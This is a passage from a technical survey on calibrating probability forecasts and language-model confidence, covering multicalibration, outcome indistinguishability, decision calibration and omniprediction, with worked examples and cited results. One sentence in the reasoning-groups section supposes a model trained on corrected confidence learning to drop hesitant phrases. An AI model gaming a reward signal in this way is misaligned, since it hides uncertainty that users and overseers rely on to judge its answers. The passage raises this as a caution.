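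Multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement, met when the average stated probability in each group matches the share of correct answers in that group. Suppose a model states 90% for half of its medical answers and 10% for the rest, and half of the answers at each confidence level are right. Its average confidence is 50%, so it is multiaccurate for medicine, but it isn't calibrated there. The model in the opening example isn't even multiaccurate, because it states 70% on average for history and gets 90% right.

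### Correcting one gap at a time

The procedure for achieving multicalibration starts with any set of stated probabilities and a sample of answers marked right or wrong. It searches for a group and a stated probability where the share of correct answers differs from that probability by more than a set tolerance. It then shifts the probabilities of those answers to close the gap, and repeats the search until no such gap remains.

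In the opening example, the search might first find the 500 medical answers, which have 70% confidence but are right 50% of the time. Lowering their confidence to 50% reduces the overall Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19. Raising the confidence of the 500 history answers to 90% then reduces it to 0.17.

When groups overlap, one correction can create a gap elsewhere. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 questions are only about history, 400 are only about medicine and 200 are about both. The model gets 90% of the pure history questions right, 50% of the pure medical ones and 70% of the mixed ones. It again states 70% confidence on every question.

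| Answers corrected | Number | Old probability | New probability | Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, at 70% | 600 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.199 |
| History, at 70% | 400 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.183 |
| History, at 57% | 200 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.180 |
| Medicine, at 57% | 400 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.178 |

The stated probability for the mixed questions falls to 57% along with the rest of medicine, then returns to 70%. After four corrections every stated probability is right, although nobody defined the mixed questions as a group.

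The search must end because every correction lowers the Brier score. Changing the stated probability for a set of answers from r to o, the share that were correct, lowers their average score by (r − o)². The overall score falls by that amount times the set's share of all answers. If the procedure corrects only gaps of at least 0.1 that affect at least 1% of answers, each correction lowers the overall score by at least 0.0001. The score can't fall below 0, so a model that starts at 0.21 needs at most 2,100 corrections, and usually far fewer.

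Practical versions also round the probabilities to a grid, so that the sets of answers don't become too small to measure. Rounding can add back a little error, but Detommaso and colleagues give a bound of fewer than 4/α² rounds that allows for it.

Requiring multicalibration reduces accuracy very little, if at all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that correcting an existing predictor raises its squared error at most slightly, and that any large change to its predictions lowers that error. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the same kind of correction lowers any proper loss. If the collection of groups is rich enough, a multicalibrated predictor is also an omnipredictor, meaning that its outputs can serve users with many different losses.

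Unlike ordinary recalibration, correcting by group can improve resolution, because it also uses the subject of the question. In the opening example, it raises the resolution of the 1,000 answers from 0 to 0.04.

### Finding the gaps

Achieving multicalibration requires a way to find any group in which the model is miscalibrated. With a short list of topics, a program can check every topic at every probability. But if each question has 100 yes/no attributes, there are about 63 million groups defined by four of them. Instead of checking each group, a developer can train a model to look for any rule in the class that is correlated with the errors, even weakly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that achieving multicalibration is essentially as hard as this learning problem, which researchers believe is intractable for many classes of rules. Practical methods such as decision trees can be used,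 but they may miss groups in which the model is miscalibrated.

The procedure also needs many marked answers. The number that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show to be sufficient grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so squaring the number of groups only doubles it. But halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by about 2.8. The number is this large partly because the procedure reuses the data. After the first few corrections, the gaps it checks depend on chance features of the same sample. To limit this, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a technique from privacy research, in which the procedure submits its current prediction and learns the observed rate only when the prediction is clearly off.

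At the 250 or so answers per confidence level estimated earlier, an audit of 20 separate topics at ten levels would need about 50,000.

### Outcomes that no test can tell apart

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts each patient's probability of surviving for five years. The board receives patients' files, each with an outcome. Either the outcomes are what really happened, or each was generated at random using the program's probability for that patient. The program satisfies outcome indistinguishability if no test in a given class gives noticeably different results in the two cases.

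The model in the opening example fails an easy test, which measures the share of answers that are both about history and correct. This share is 45% in the real data, but only 35% if we generate the outcomes from the model's 70% probability. The 10-point difference is the 20-point gap on history answers multiplied by their share of all answers, which is one half.

Dwork and colleagues define four levels, according to how much access the auditor has to the predictor.

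| Level | What the auditor has besides the case and its outcome | Related requirement |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | Multiaccuracy |
| Sample access | The probability stated for that case | Multicalibration |
| Oracle access | Probabilities for any cases the auditor chooses | Stronger than multicalibration |
| Code access | The program itself | Strongest of the four |

For the model that states 90% or 10% for its medical answers, an auditor needs to see the stated probabilities to tell the real data from the generated data. Half of the medical answers are correct in both, so an auditor who sees only topics and outcomes finds no difference. An auditor who also sees the probabilities can count the medical answers that have 90% and are correct. These make up 25% of the medical answers in the real data and 45% in the generated data.

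Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability can each be translated into the other. Any group and stated probability can be turned into a test like the one just described. Conversely, each test defines two groups, the cases it accepts when the outcome is "correct" and the cases it accepts when the outcome is "wrong", and a predictor that is calibrated within both groups passes the test. The translation hardly changes the complexity of the groups or tests, so an auditor can use whichever is more convenient.

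Oracle access is much more demanding than sample access. With sample access, the size of the predictor needed to pass grows in proportion to the size of the tests. With oracle access, Dwork and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of a counting problem, that a predictor may need to be almost as complicated as the true probabilities, even though every test is simple. This is because an auditor can use the predictor's answers on easy cases to check its answers on harder ones. They conclude that auditors of criminal risk scores should at least be able to query the program, not just see its past predictions. The same argument applies to a language model, since an auditor who can ask new questions can run tests that a file of old answers doesn't allow.

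### Passing every test without being right

A predictor can pass every test in a class and still be far from the true probabilities. Suppose each question asks whether a very large number is the product of two large primes or of three, and half the numbers are of each kind. Each answer is fixed, so the true probability of "two" is always 0 or 1. But nobody knows a fast way to tell which kind a number is, so a model that always states 50% will pass all the fast tests that anyone knows how to write. Dwork and colleagues use an abstract version of this case and call 50% the best computationally feasible understanding of the outcomes.

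The guarantee is therefore relative to the tests. Failing a test shows that a predictor's probabilities are wrong, but passing them all shows only that this class of tests can't improve on those probabilities. If someone later found a fast way to factor large numbers, the 50% predictor would fail.

### What happens to the base-rate answerer

The introduction's model, which assigned 62% to all 1,000 answers, fails multicalibration if the collection of groups includes a reasonably large one in which its accuracy isn't about 62%.

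The correction procedure can turn a forecaster that always gives the base rate into an informative one. Forecaster A in the earlier example gave 0.5 to all 100 statements. If the groups are "plausible statements" and "all statements", the procedure raises the 50 plausible ones to 0.8, then lowers those still at 0.5 to 0.2, because only 20% of them are true. The result is forecaster B. Adding a group for geography would remove B's grouping loss on the plausible statements.

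Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) point out in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* that if every possible case has its own group, the predictor must equal the true probability, which no sample is big enough to achieve. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) similarly note in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that one can nearly always construct a group on which an imperfect predictor fails, such as the set of cases it gets wrong. A developer cannot use such a group, because nobody can tell whether a new question belongs to it until somebody has checked the answer.

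When the groups are few and broad, a model can be multicalibrated by stating its average accuracy for each group. If the only groups are history and medicine, and the model gets 90% of history questions and 50% of medical questions right, it can state 90% for every history answer and 50% for every medical one. These confidences don't show which answers within a subject are more doubtful. Multicalibration over these two groups can't reveal this, but a proper score can.

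### Multicalibrated confidence for language models

Lending data come with attributes such as age and income, but a question to a language model is only text, so Detommaso and colleagues create groups in two ways. The first converts each prompt to a list of numbers representing its meaning and clusters prompts with similar numbers. The second asks a language model yes/no questions about the prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics or is ambiguous. Their initial confidence score is the probability that a model gives to "True" rather than "False" when asked whether an answer is correct.

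They tested the method with four models of 2022 and 2023, including Mistral 7B, on six sets of questions. The basic procedure overfitted, meaning that it adapted to chance patterns in the calibration data. They changed it in three respects. Each correction covers all answers in a group above or below some confidence, which gives larger samples. It rescales the confidences instead of shifting them all by the same amount. And the procedure stops when the error on separate data no longer falls, or when the next correction would affect too few answers. These are the average squared errors:

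| Question set | Uncorrected | Rescaled, no groups | Basic multicalibration | Modified multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.246 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.305 | 0.202 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

Most of the improvement comes from rescaling, which adjusts all the confidences with two fitted numbers and ignores the groups. Using the groups lowers the error by at most another 0.004, and basic multicalibration is worse than rescaling on all six sets.

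The modified method had a smaller calibration error than rescaling in all 16 subjects of MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, but the difference was usually small. In medicine, the typical gap fell from about 25 percentage points to 8 with either method. In religion, it was still about 25 points after the modified method. Detommaso and colleagues add that their guarantees hold only for prompts like those in the calibration data, which excludes prompts written to fool the system.

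### When the correction is worth making

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. Examples used to correct a model are not available to train it, so the researchers compared multicalibration with training on all the examples and with ordinary recalibration.

For simple neural networks on the tabular data, multicalibration did not improve the error of the worst-calibrated group. Models that were calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too, which fits theoretical work on how minimizing a proper loss can itself produce multicalibration. Multicalibration algorithms helped more with models that were initially poorly calibrated, and with large image and language models, for which there was more data. They were also very sensitive to their settings,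 whereas ordinary recalibration sometimes did nearly as well with no settings to choose.

These results may not carry over to question answering. Hansen and colleagues mostly chose groups defined by attributes relevant to fairness, such as race, sex and age, and their text tasks were classifying comments and product reviews. According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), another practical obstacle is that the algorithms round the predictions again at every correction.

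Overall calibration isn't enough when a model answers questions in several languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that LLaMA 3, which was trained mainly on English, is calibrated only in English, while Aya, which was designed to be multilingual, is overconfident in every language. The paper proposes reading confidence from the model's intermediate layers instead of its last one, and choosing those layers separately for each language.

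### Groups based on how the model reasoned

Fedorova and colleagues add groups based on the model's reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer. A language model answers questions about this text, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, revises an earlier claim or considers several plausible answers. They did this for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on four question sets.

One of their examples closely resembles the opening one, except that the difference lies within a single topic. Among computer-security answers with a corrected confidence of 70% to 80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% were right. But only 50.0% of the answers reached after considering several plausible answers were right, compared with 90.6% of the other 53. The 50.0% figure is based on about 34 answers, so the true rate could be anywhere from a third to two thirds, and the researchers selected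 this case as an illustration. Still, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The overall results, on answers not used for the corrections, are better evidence:

| Brier score | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Recalibrated without groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
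| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Groups matter more here than in the study by Detommaso and colleagues. Using both topic and reasoning groups lowers the score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with topic groups alone, while calibration within topics stays about the same. Reasoning groups help more than topic groups on three of the four sets. The exception is PopQA, which has many obscure facts. Reasoning groups alone also improve calibration within topics, compared with recalibration without groups. One likely reason is that hesitant reasoning signals the same kind of error in different subjects. In all six MMLU topics plotted, recalibration without groups overestimates the accuracy of highly confident answers whose reasoning expresses uncertainty.

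Adding groups can make the stated probabilities less accurate, though. Fedorova and colleagues give an example with three equally common kinds of question, which a model answers correctly 100%, 0% and 60% of the time, and for which it states 20%, 80% and 20%. If the only group contains the first two kinds, the procedure corrects those to 100% and 0% and leaves the third at 20%. If there is also a group containing all the questions, the largest available correction at the start raises everything at 20% to 80%, so the model states 80% for all three kinds. With the loose tolerance in the example, the procedure stops there. The average squared distance from the true rates is then 0.24, compared with 0.05 without the second group. A developer should therefore check the Brier score on separate data after adding groups.

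Fedorova and colleagues do not use the corrected confidence to train the model, so the correction gives the model no incentive to change its reasoning. If a developer used the corrected confidence as a reward, the model could learn to leave out hesitant phrases, and the groups based on those phrases would become less informative.

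## Requiring calibration for users' decisions: decision calibration and omniprediction

The harm a miscalibrated probability does depends on how the user acts on it. Suppose a user gains 0.15 by acting on a true statement and loses 0.85 by acting on a false one, and so acts only on probabilities above 0.85. Forecaster C, from the earlier example, gives 0.9 to 50 plausible statements, of which 40 are true. The user expects to gain 0.9 × 0.15 − 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.05 per action, but the actual average is 0.8 × 0.15 − 0.2 × 0.85 = −0.05. With forecaster A, who always says 0.5, this user would never act and so would lose nothing, even though A's Brier score of 0.25 is worse than C's 0.17.

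The table gives total payoffs over all 100 statements for users with different thresholds. A user with threshold t gains 1 − t by acting on a true statement and loses t by acting on a false one. Forecaster B states the true rates, 0.8 and 0.2.

| Threshold | Following A | Following B | Following C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 35 | 35 | 32.5 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
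| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |

### Protecting every user at once

Choosing a different scoring rule does not solve the problem. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which half of the events happen, and a forecaster who says only 0% or 100% is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. A user can bet that each event will happen, winning 0.9 or losing 0.1, or that it will not, winning 0.1 or losing 0.9. A user who relies on the 50% base rate always bets that the event will happen and wins 0.4 on average, while one who follows the forecaster wins only 0.3.

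They prove that every bounded proper rule has this weakness. For any such rule, some forecaster scores as well as the base rate but leaves some user much worse off than the base rate would. This happens because a user's payoff from following a forecast is itself a proper score. A rule like the Brier score averages over many such users, so the average can be good even when some of them lose.

Calibration protects all of these users. A user's regret is the extra payoff the user would have had by relying on the base rate instead of the forecasts. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no user's average regret exceeds four times the exact expected calibration error. Users of a perfectly calibrated forecaster therefore never do worse, on average, than they would with the base rate. The bound is loose for C, whose exact error of 0.1 allows a regret of 0.4 per statement,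 while the user in the opening example lost 0.025.

Calibration is sufficient but not necessary for users to follow forecasts without regret. The forecaster who says 0.49 before every failure and 0.51 before every success has an exact calibration error of 0.49, but nobody loses by following those forecasts. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore define the U-calibration error as the largest regret of any user with bounded payoffs. It is zero for this forecaster and large if the forecaster swaps the two forecasts, whereas the smooth calibration error is about 0.005 in both cases.

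An auditor can check forecasts without testing every possible user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the highest regret among users with a single threshold is at least half the highest regret among all users, so the auditor only needs to compare, at each threshold, the payoff from following the forecasts with the payoff from following the base rate.

U-calibration is also easier to guarantee than calibration when an adversary chooses the outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues' forecaster keeps total regret over T events to the order of √T, while an earlier proof shows that no forecaster can guarantee a total calibration error that grows more slowly than about T^0.528.

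### Regret against relabelled forecasts

The base rate is a low standard. Forecaster A meets it exactly, and a badly underconfident forecaster can meet it too. Suppose a forecaster says 0.6 for the plausible statements and 0.4 for the implausible ones. No user does worse with these forecasts than with the base rate, so the U-calibration error is zero. But a user with a threshold of 0.7 never acts, although acting on each plausible statement would gain 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 on average.

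Swap regret measures this loss as the extra payoff a user could have had by choosing, in hindsight, the best action for each stated probability (for example, "act whenever the forecast is 0.6"). The user with threshold 0.7 has a swap regret of 0.1 on half of the statements, which averages to 0.05 per statement. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) restates a result from the 1990s that forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if no user has any swap regret. It also describes Hu and Wu's Calibration Decision Loss, which is the largest swap regret of any user whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

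For yes/no events, this stronger guarantee is also easier to achieve than calibration. Hu and Wu showed in 2024 that a forecaster can keep every user's total swap regret to roughly the order of √T, however many actions the users choose from. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) proves that a comparably strong guarantee for forecasts of many quantities at once, also independent of the number of actions, would yield a much better method for calibrating such forecasts than any known. A developer forecasting many possible outcomes should therefore expect to limit how many actions users have.

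### Decision calibration

Prediction tasks often have many possible outcomes. A model that reads a photograph of a skin lesion may give a probability to each of seven conditions. Full calibration would require that, among all patients who receive the same seven probabilities, the conditions occur at those rates. Even if the model rounds each probability to the nearest 10%, there are 8,008 possible sets of probabilities. An auditor would need about two million patients to check each set on 250 of them. With 1,000 outcomes, there would be about 3 × 10²³ possible sets.

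Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, avoid this problem by requiring only what users need to make decisions. A predictor is decision calibrated for a family of users if each user's expected loss, computed from the predictions, equals their actual average loss. This must hold both when the user follows their own best rule and when they follow the best rule of any other user in the family. In the opening example, the user expected to gain 0.05 per action but lost 0.05, so C is not decision calibrated for any family that includes this user.

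The definition gives each user two guarantees. The first is an accurate estimate of the average loss, so a hospital can plan for the consequences of its treatment decisions before it learns who was ill, which it may never find out. The second is that the user's own rule is at least as good as any other rule in the family. No other rule has a lower expected loss under the predictions, and since the predictions give the correct average loss for every rule in the family, none has a lower actual average loss either.

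Decision calibration needs far less data because a user with three possible actions divides the possible sets of probabilities into only three regions, one for each action. Expected loss is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so straight lines or flat planes separate the regions. Zhao and colleagues prove that a predictor is decision calibrated for all users with K actions exactly when, for every such division, the average prediction in each region matches the average outcome. These boundaries are simple enough that one sample is enough to check all the divisions to within a small tolerance ε, and its size grows only polynomially with the number of classes, K and 1/ε.

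The correction procedure works like the one for multicalibration, but each round searches for the division with the largest gaps and shifts the predictions in each region by that region's average gap. It takes at most on the order of K/ε² rounds.

Finding the worst division is hard because it requires a search over all possible boundaries. Zhao and colleagues replace the sharp boundaries with gradual ones so that the standard method for training neural networks can do the search. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that the exact search is computationally intractable in general, even for two actions. A developer who uses the procedure can therefore miss a user for whom the predictions fail.

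Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a skin-lesion classifier that was about 90% accurate. For a hospital deciding whether to treat a patient, the actual loss was generally much greater than the predicted loss before the correction and nearly equal to it afterwards. They also tested 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions each. The gap between predicted and actual loss shrank within about five rounds, both on average and in the worst case, and the losses themselves fell slightly. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in up to 1,000 categories, the improvement was smaller and the method was more prone to overfitting, even with 40,000 images for the correction. In both experiments, the correction improved users' predictions of their losses more than it improved their decisions.

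Zhao and colleagues prove that confidence calibration, meaning that a model's top answer is right as often as its stated confidence implies, is equivalent to decision calibration for users who either accept the top answer or say "I don't know". A question-answering system with calibrated confidence therefore serves those users well, but confidence calibration does not guarantee this for a doctor who chooses between treatments using the probabilities of several diagnoses.

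The guarantee weakens gradually when calibration is only approximate. According to *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025), a user's swap regret is at most 2 × L × (number of actions) × ε, where L limits how strongly payoffs depend on the outcome and ε is the calibration tolerance. With L = 1, three actions and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is 0.06.

The loss can depend nonlinearly on an outcome such as next week's demand for hospital beds. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) considers describing each outcome by a list of features, so that the loss becomes a weighted sum again, but the list may have to be extremely long or infinite. The paper proves that the amount of data needed grows with the length of the list if users always take the exact best action. It then gives algorithms that avoid this growth for users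 who respond smoothly. Such a user is slightly more likely to act at 0.86 than at 0.84, rather than switching abruptly at a threshold of 0.85, which is probably closer to how people behave.

### One predictor for many losses

So far, users have relied only on the stated probability, but a user often knows more. For example, the model that states 70% for every answer may be right 90% of the time in history and 50% in medicine. A user with a threshold of 0.6 gains an average of 0.1 per answer by acting on all of them, but loses 0.1 on each medical answer. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) likewise argues that acting on calibrated predictions from clinical models is, on average, no worse than treating everybody or nobody, but can harm subgroups. The user in the example would do better to ignore the model's number and follow the simple rule of acting only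 on history answers, which gains 0.3 on half of the answers, or 0.15 overall.

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, define an omnipredictor as a single predictor that works for every loss function in a given family. It is compared with a collection of competing rules, each of which chooses an action from the known facts about a case. Once the user names a loss from the family, a simple transformation of the predicted probability gives actions whose average loss is at most slightly higher than that of the best competing rule for that loss. In the paper's medical example, the same probability of infection has to support two decisions with very different losses: whether someone may go for a walk and whether they may work in a nursing home.

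The usual practice of training one model for one loss cannot provide this. Suppose a patient has two test results, x and y, and the chance of disease is x/(x + y). A user with a threshold of 0.5 should treat when x is greater than y, and a user with a threshold of 0.8 should treat when x is greater than 4y. A model trained only for the first decision learns which result is larger, and recalibrating its output cannot recover whether x is greater than 4y.

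Gopalan and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for convex losses, those for which the average of two actions is never worse than the average of their losses. Their version of multicalibration requires that, among cases with the same stated probability, a competing rule's actions have almost no correlation with the outcomes. The proof takes all the cases to which the predictor gives, say, 0.7, and shows that the competing rule gains almost nothing by treating them differently:

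- Replace the rule's actions on the cases where the event happened by their average, and do the same for the cases where it did not. Because the loss is convex, this can only lower it.
- Since the actions are almost uncorrelated with the outcomes, the two averages are nearly equal. Replacing both by a single overall average therefore raises the loss only slightly.
- The rule now takes the same action in every case. The event happens in 70% of them, so the best single action is the one a user would choose on reading 0.7, which is what the omnipredictor's user does.

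Suppose the correlation, measured as a covariance, is at most α on average, and the loss changes by at most B for each unit of change in the action. Then the user's loss exceeds the best rule's by at most 2αB, which is 0.02 when α = 0.01 and B = 1.

The argument fails for non-convex losses. Gopalan and colleagues show this with three coin tosses, where the event is an even number of heads. No single toss gives any information about the event, so a predictor that always outputs 0.5 is multicalibrated for every weighted sum of the tosses. But if the loss depends only on whether the action is above or below zero, the rule "number of heads minus 1.5" is right in six of the eight equally likely cases, while a user who knows only the 0.5 is right in four.

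A refinement called loss outcome indistinguishability removes the need for convexity. It uses the loss itself as the test that must not distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn from the predictor's probabilities. If the predictor passes, then

user's actual loss = user's simulated loss ≤ rule's simulated loss = rule's actual loss,

with each equality holding approximately. The inequality holds because the user's action is the best one according to the predictions. The first equality is decision calibration. The last needs only multiaccuracy, but for a function computed from both the rule and the loss, namely the difference between the rule's loss if the event happens and if it does not. The 0.5 predictor in the coin example fails this requirement. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) summarizes the result as omniprediction from calibration plus multiaccuracy,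 even for non-convex losses. Multiaccuracy is weaker than multicalibration, but the developer has to include the functions for every loss that users may have.

Later work has mostly reduced the amount of data needed. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) shows that, with n marked examples, neither of these two routes can reduce the error faster than n^(−2/5), while the best possible rate is n^(−1/2). Halving the error by either route therefore takes at least 5.7 times as many examples, compared with 4 times as many at the best possible rate. The paper also shows that without a limited set of competing rules, omniprediction amounts to estimating the true probability of every case. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) constructs omnipredictors that assign probabilities without randomness, and *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications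 to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) extends the method to more than two outcomes.

For question answering, the competing rules could be conditions such as "the question is about medicine" or "the reasoning sounds hesitant". A user who acts on the stated confidence is then guaranteed to do nearly as well as one who also applies the best of these rules. The guarantee does not cover rules the developer did not include.

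### Scoring language models by the decisions they support

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the confidence that language models state. Its Behavioral Alignment Score, the asymmetric rule described earlier, averages the answer-or-abstain payoffs of users with thresholds from 0 to 1, weighting each threshold equally. An answer with stated confidence s scores s if it is right and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong.

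The rule is strictly proper, because every threshold has a positive weight. A model that gives every answer 0% confidence scores 0, because every user then rejects every answer. A negative score therefore means the average user would have done better to ignore the model.

The Behavioral Alignment Score penalizes overconfidence much more than underconfidence. Suppose one of two answers is right. A model that gives both answers 99.9% confidence has the same Brier score and log score as one that gives both 0.1%, but its Behavioral Alignment Score is −2.45, compared with 0.0005 for the other model. Wu and colleagues regard this as a good match for settings where a confident mistake is worse than a missed answer. Even with equal weight on every threshold, however, cautious users affect the score more because the payoffs make their stakes much larger.

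They tested twelve models, none of them among today's strongest, on SimpleQA, MedQA (medical exam questions) and AIME (mathematics competition problems). All twelve scored between 0.39 and 0.76 on MedQA and below zero on SimpleQA. On AIME, GPT-4o got 11.7% of the problems right and scored −5.06, while GPT-oss-120B got 75% right and scored 0.57.

Calibration error can miss these differences. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same expected calibration error, 68.1% and 68.8%, and ranked their answers about equally well. But on Wu and colleagues' score, Llama 3.3 got −2.97 and Mistral Medium −1.26, because more of Llama's wrong answers had a confidence near 100%. The log score already penalizes such errors, and Wu and colleagues found that it was highly correlated with their score across the models and question sets.

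Two remedies were also tested on SimpleQA. The first was to ask the model for its three most likely answers, with probabilities that add up to 1. The second was to recalibrate its stated confidence using 1,000 separate questions. The last column of this table is the score the model would get if its stated confidence in every answer were its overall accuracy, calculated here from the accuracies in the main results.

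| Model | Accuracy | Confidence as stated | Three candidates | Recalibrated | Accuracy for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | −2.97 | −0.25 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 19.6% | −0.88 | −0.50 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12.0% | −0.66 | −0.22 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | −3.63 | −0.61 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | −3.86 | −0.42 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

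Wu and colleagues conclude that recalibration makes confidence substantially more reliable, and it also prevents large losses. But the recalibrated scores are about the same as those in the last column, so users gained almost nothing beyond what they would from knowing how often the model is right overall. The remaining problem is resolution, which recalibration can't improve.

A few confidently wrong answers can also determine the whole score. Wu and colleagues cap the confidence at 0.9999, so a wrong answer stated as certain scores −8.2. One such answer in every hundred lowers the average by 0.08, which is more than any recalibrated model in the table scores. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses the score to evaluate AI agents, attributes its comparison methods' large negative scores to near-certain confidence in failed attempts. An auditor who reports this score should also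 report the payoff at a few thresholds, to show whether a low average comes from all users or only from the most cautious.

### Users who misread probabilities

All of these guarantees assume that users take a stated probability at face value and choose the best action for it. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) model people's judgments with two numbers. One measures whether a person's probabilities are too extreme or not extreme enough, and the other whether they are too high or too low overall. Their main finding is that an AI with miscalibrated probabilities can leave people better calibrated.

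Forecasters B and C show how this can happen. Suppose a user mentally pulls every probability towards 0.5, treating 0.9 as 0.8 and 0.8 as about 0.7. With a threshold of 0.75, this user does not act on B's accurate 0.8 and misses a gain of 0.05 on each plausible statement. C's exaggerated 0.9 leads the same user to the correct belief of 0.8, so the user acts.

A developer should still be reluctant to exaggerate probabilities on purpose. The user in the opening example took C's 0.9 literally and lost money, and a single published number can't suit both people. If users can state their payoffs, the software can compare a calibrated probability with each user's threshold and recommend an action, so they don't have to interpret the number. Users who can't state their payoffs still have to interpret it, and the developer needs to test how they do.

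## When training on a proper loss makes a neural network calibrated

A proper scoring rule gives its best expected score to the true probabilities, so a model that reached the best possible score would be calibrated. Real training stops well short of that, once adjusting the parameters of a network of a given size hardly improves the score. The resulting probabilities may be far from the true ones but still calibrated, depending on what kinds of improvement in the score remain possible.

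In machine learning, a loss is a score that training tries to lower. The Brier score is already a loss, and reversing the sign of the log score gives the log loss. Both are proper losses.

### A best-fitting model that is miscalibrated

Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of measurements into a probability using a fixed S-shaped curve. The user guide of the software library scikit-learn claimed that logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it minimizes the log loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with a single measurement x. Half of the outcomes are 0 and half are 1. The values of x are spread evenly between −3 and 1 when the outcome is 0, and between −1 and 3 when it is 1.

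The curve with the lowest log loss here is approximately 1/(1 + e^(−1.45x)).

| Value of x | Share of cases | True chance of a 1 | Probability from the best curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1 | 25% | 0% | 1% to 19% |
| −1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 19% to 81% |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 100% | 81% to 99% |

Only half of the cases to which the model gives a 75% chance are 1s, while all of those to which it gives 85% are. Logistic regression could be calibrated by giving x no weight and always predicting 50%, but that would have a log loss of 0.69, against 0.42 for the best logistic curve, so training moves away from it. Predicting the true chances would have a loss of 0.35, but a logistic curve can't match them because they rise in two steps.

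### The post-processing gap

Relabelling the model's outputs would correct its miscalibration. Probabilities below 19% would become 0%, those above 81% would become 100%, and the rest would become 50%. More generally, Błasiok and colleagues show that under a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its probabilities lowers the expected loss.

Suppose the answers a model gives with 0.7 confidence are right 60% of the time. Relabelling them as 0.6 lowers their average Brier score by (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. Relabelling of this kind can always reduce the loss of a miscalibrated model but never that of a calibrated one, so a model can be calibrated even when its loss is far from the lowest possible.

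Some models can relabel freely. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases into groups and assigns each group a number, and training can change any of these numbers without affecting the others. A neural network can't easily make such abrupt changes, so Błasiok and colleagues allow only gradual relabelling, in which the correction may not change by more than the stated probability does. If the correction lowers 0.70 by 0.10, it must lower 0.72 by between 0.08 and 0.12. The post-processing gap is the amount by which the best gradual relabelling would lower the average Brier score:

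gap = (current Brier score) − (lowest Brier score after gradual relabelling).

They prove that it bounds the smooth calibration error from both sides:

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error).

A model with a gap of zero is therefore perfectly calibrated, and one with a small gap is nearly calibrated. The bound on the calibration error is the square root of the gap, so the gap must be very small to guarantee a small error. If gradual relabelling could improve the Brier score by only 0.001, the smooth calibration error could still be about 0.03, and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires a gap of at most 0.0001.

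The proof of the left-hand inequality constructs a relabelling. Let β be the smooth calibration error and w the gradual weight that attains it, so that the average of w(p) × (y − p) is β. Now change every stated probability p to p + βw(p). Multiplying out the square gives

new Brier score = old Brier score − 2β × β + β² × (average of w²).

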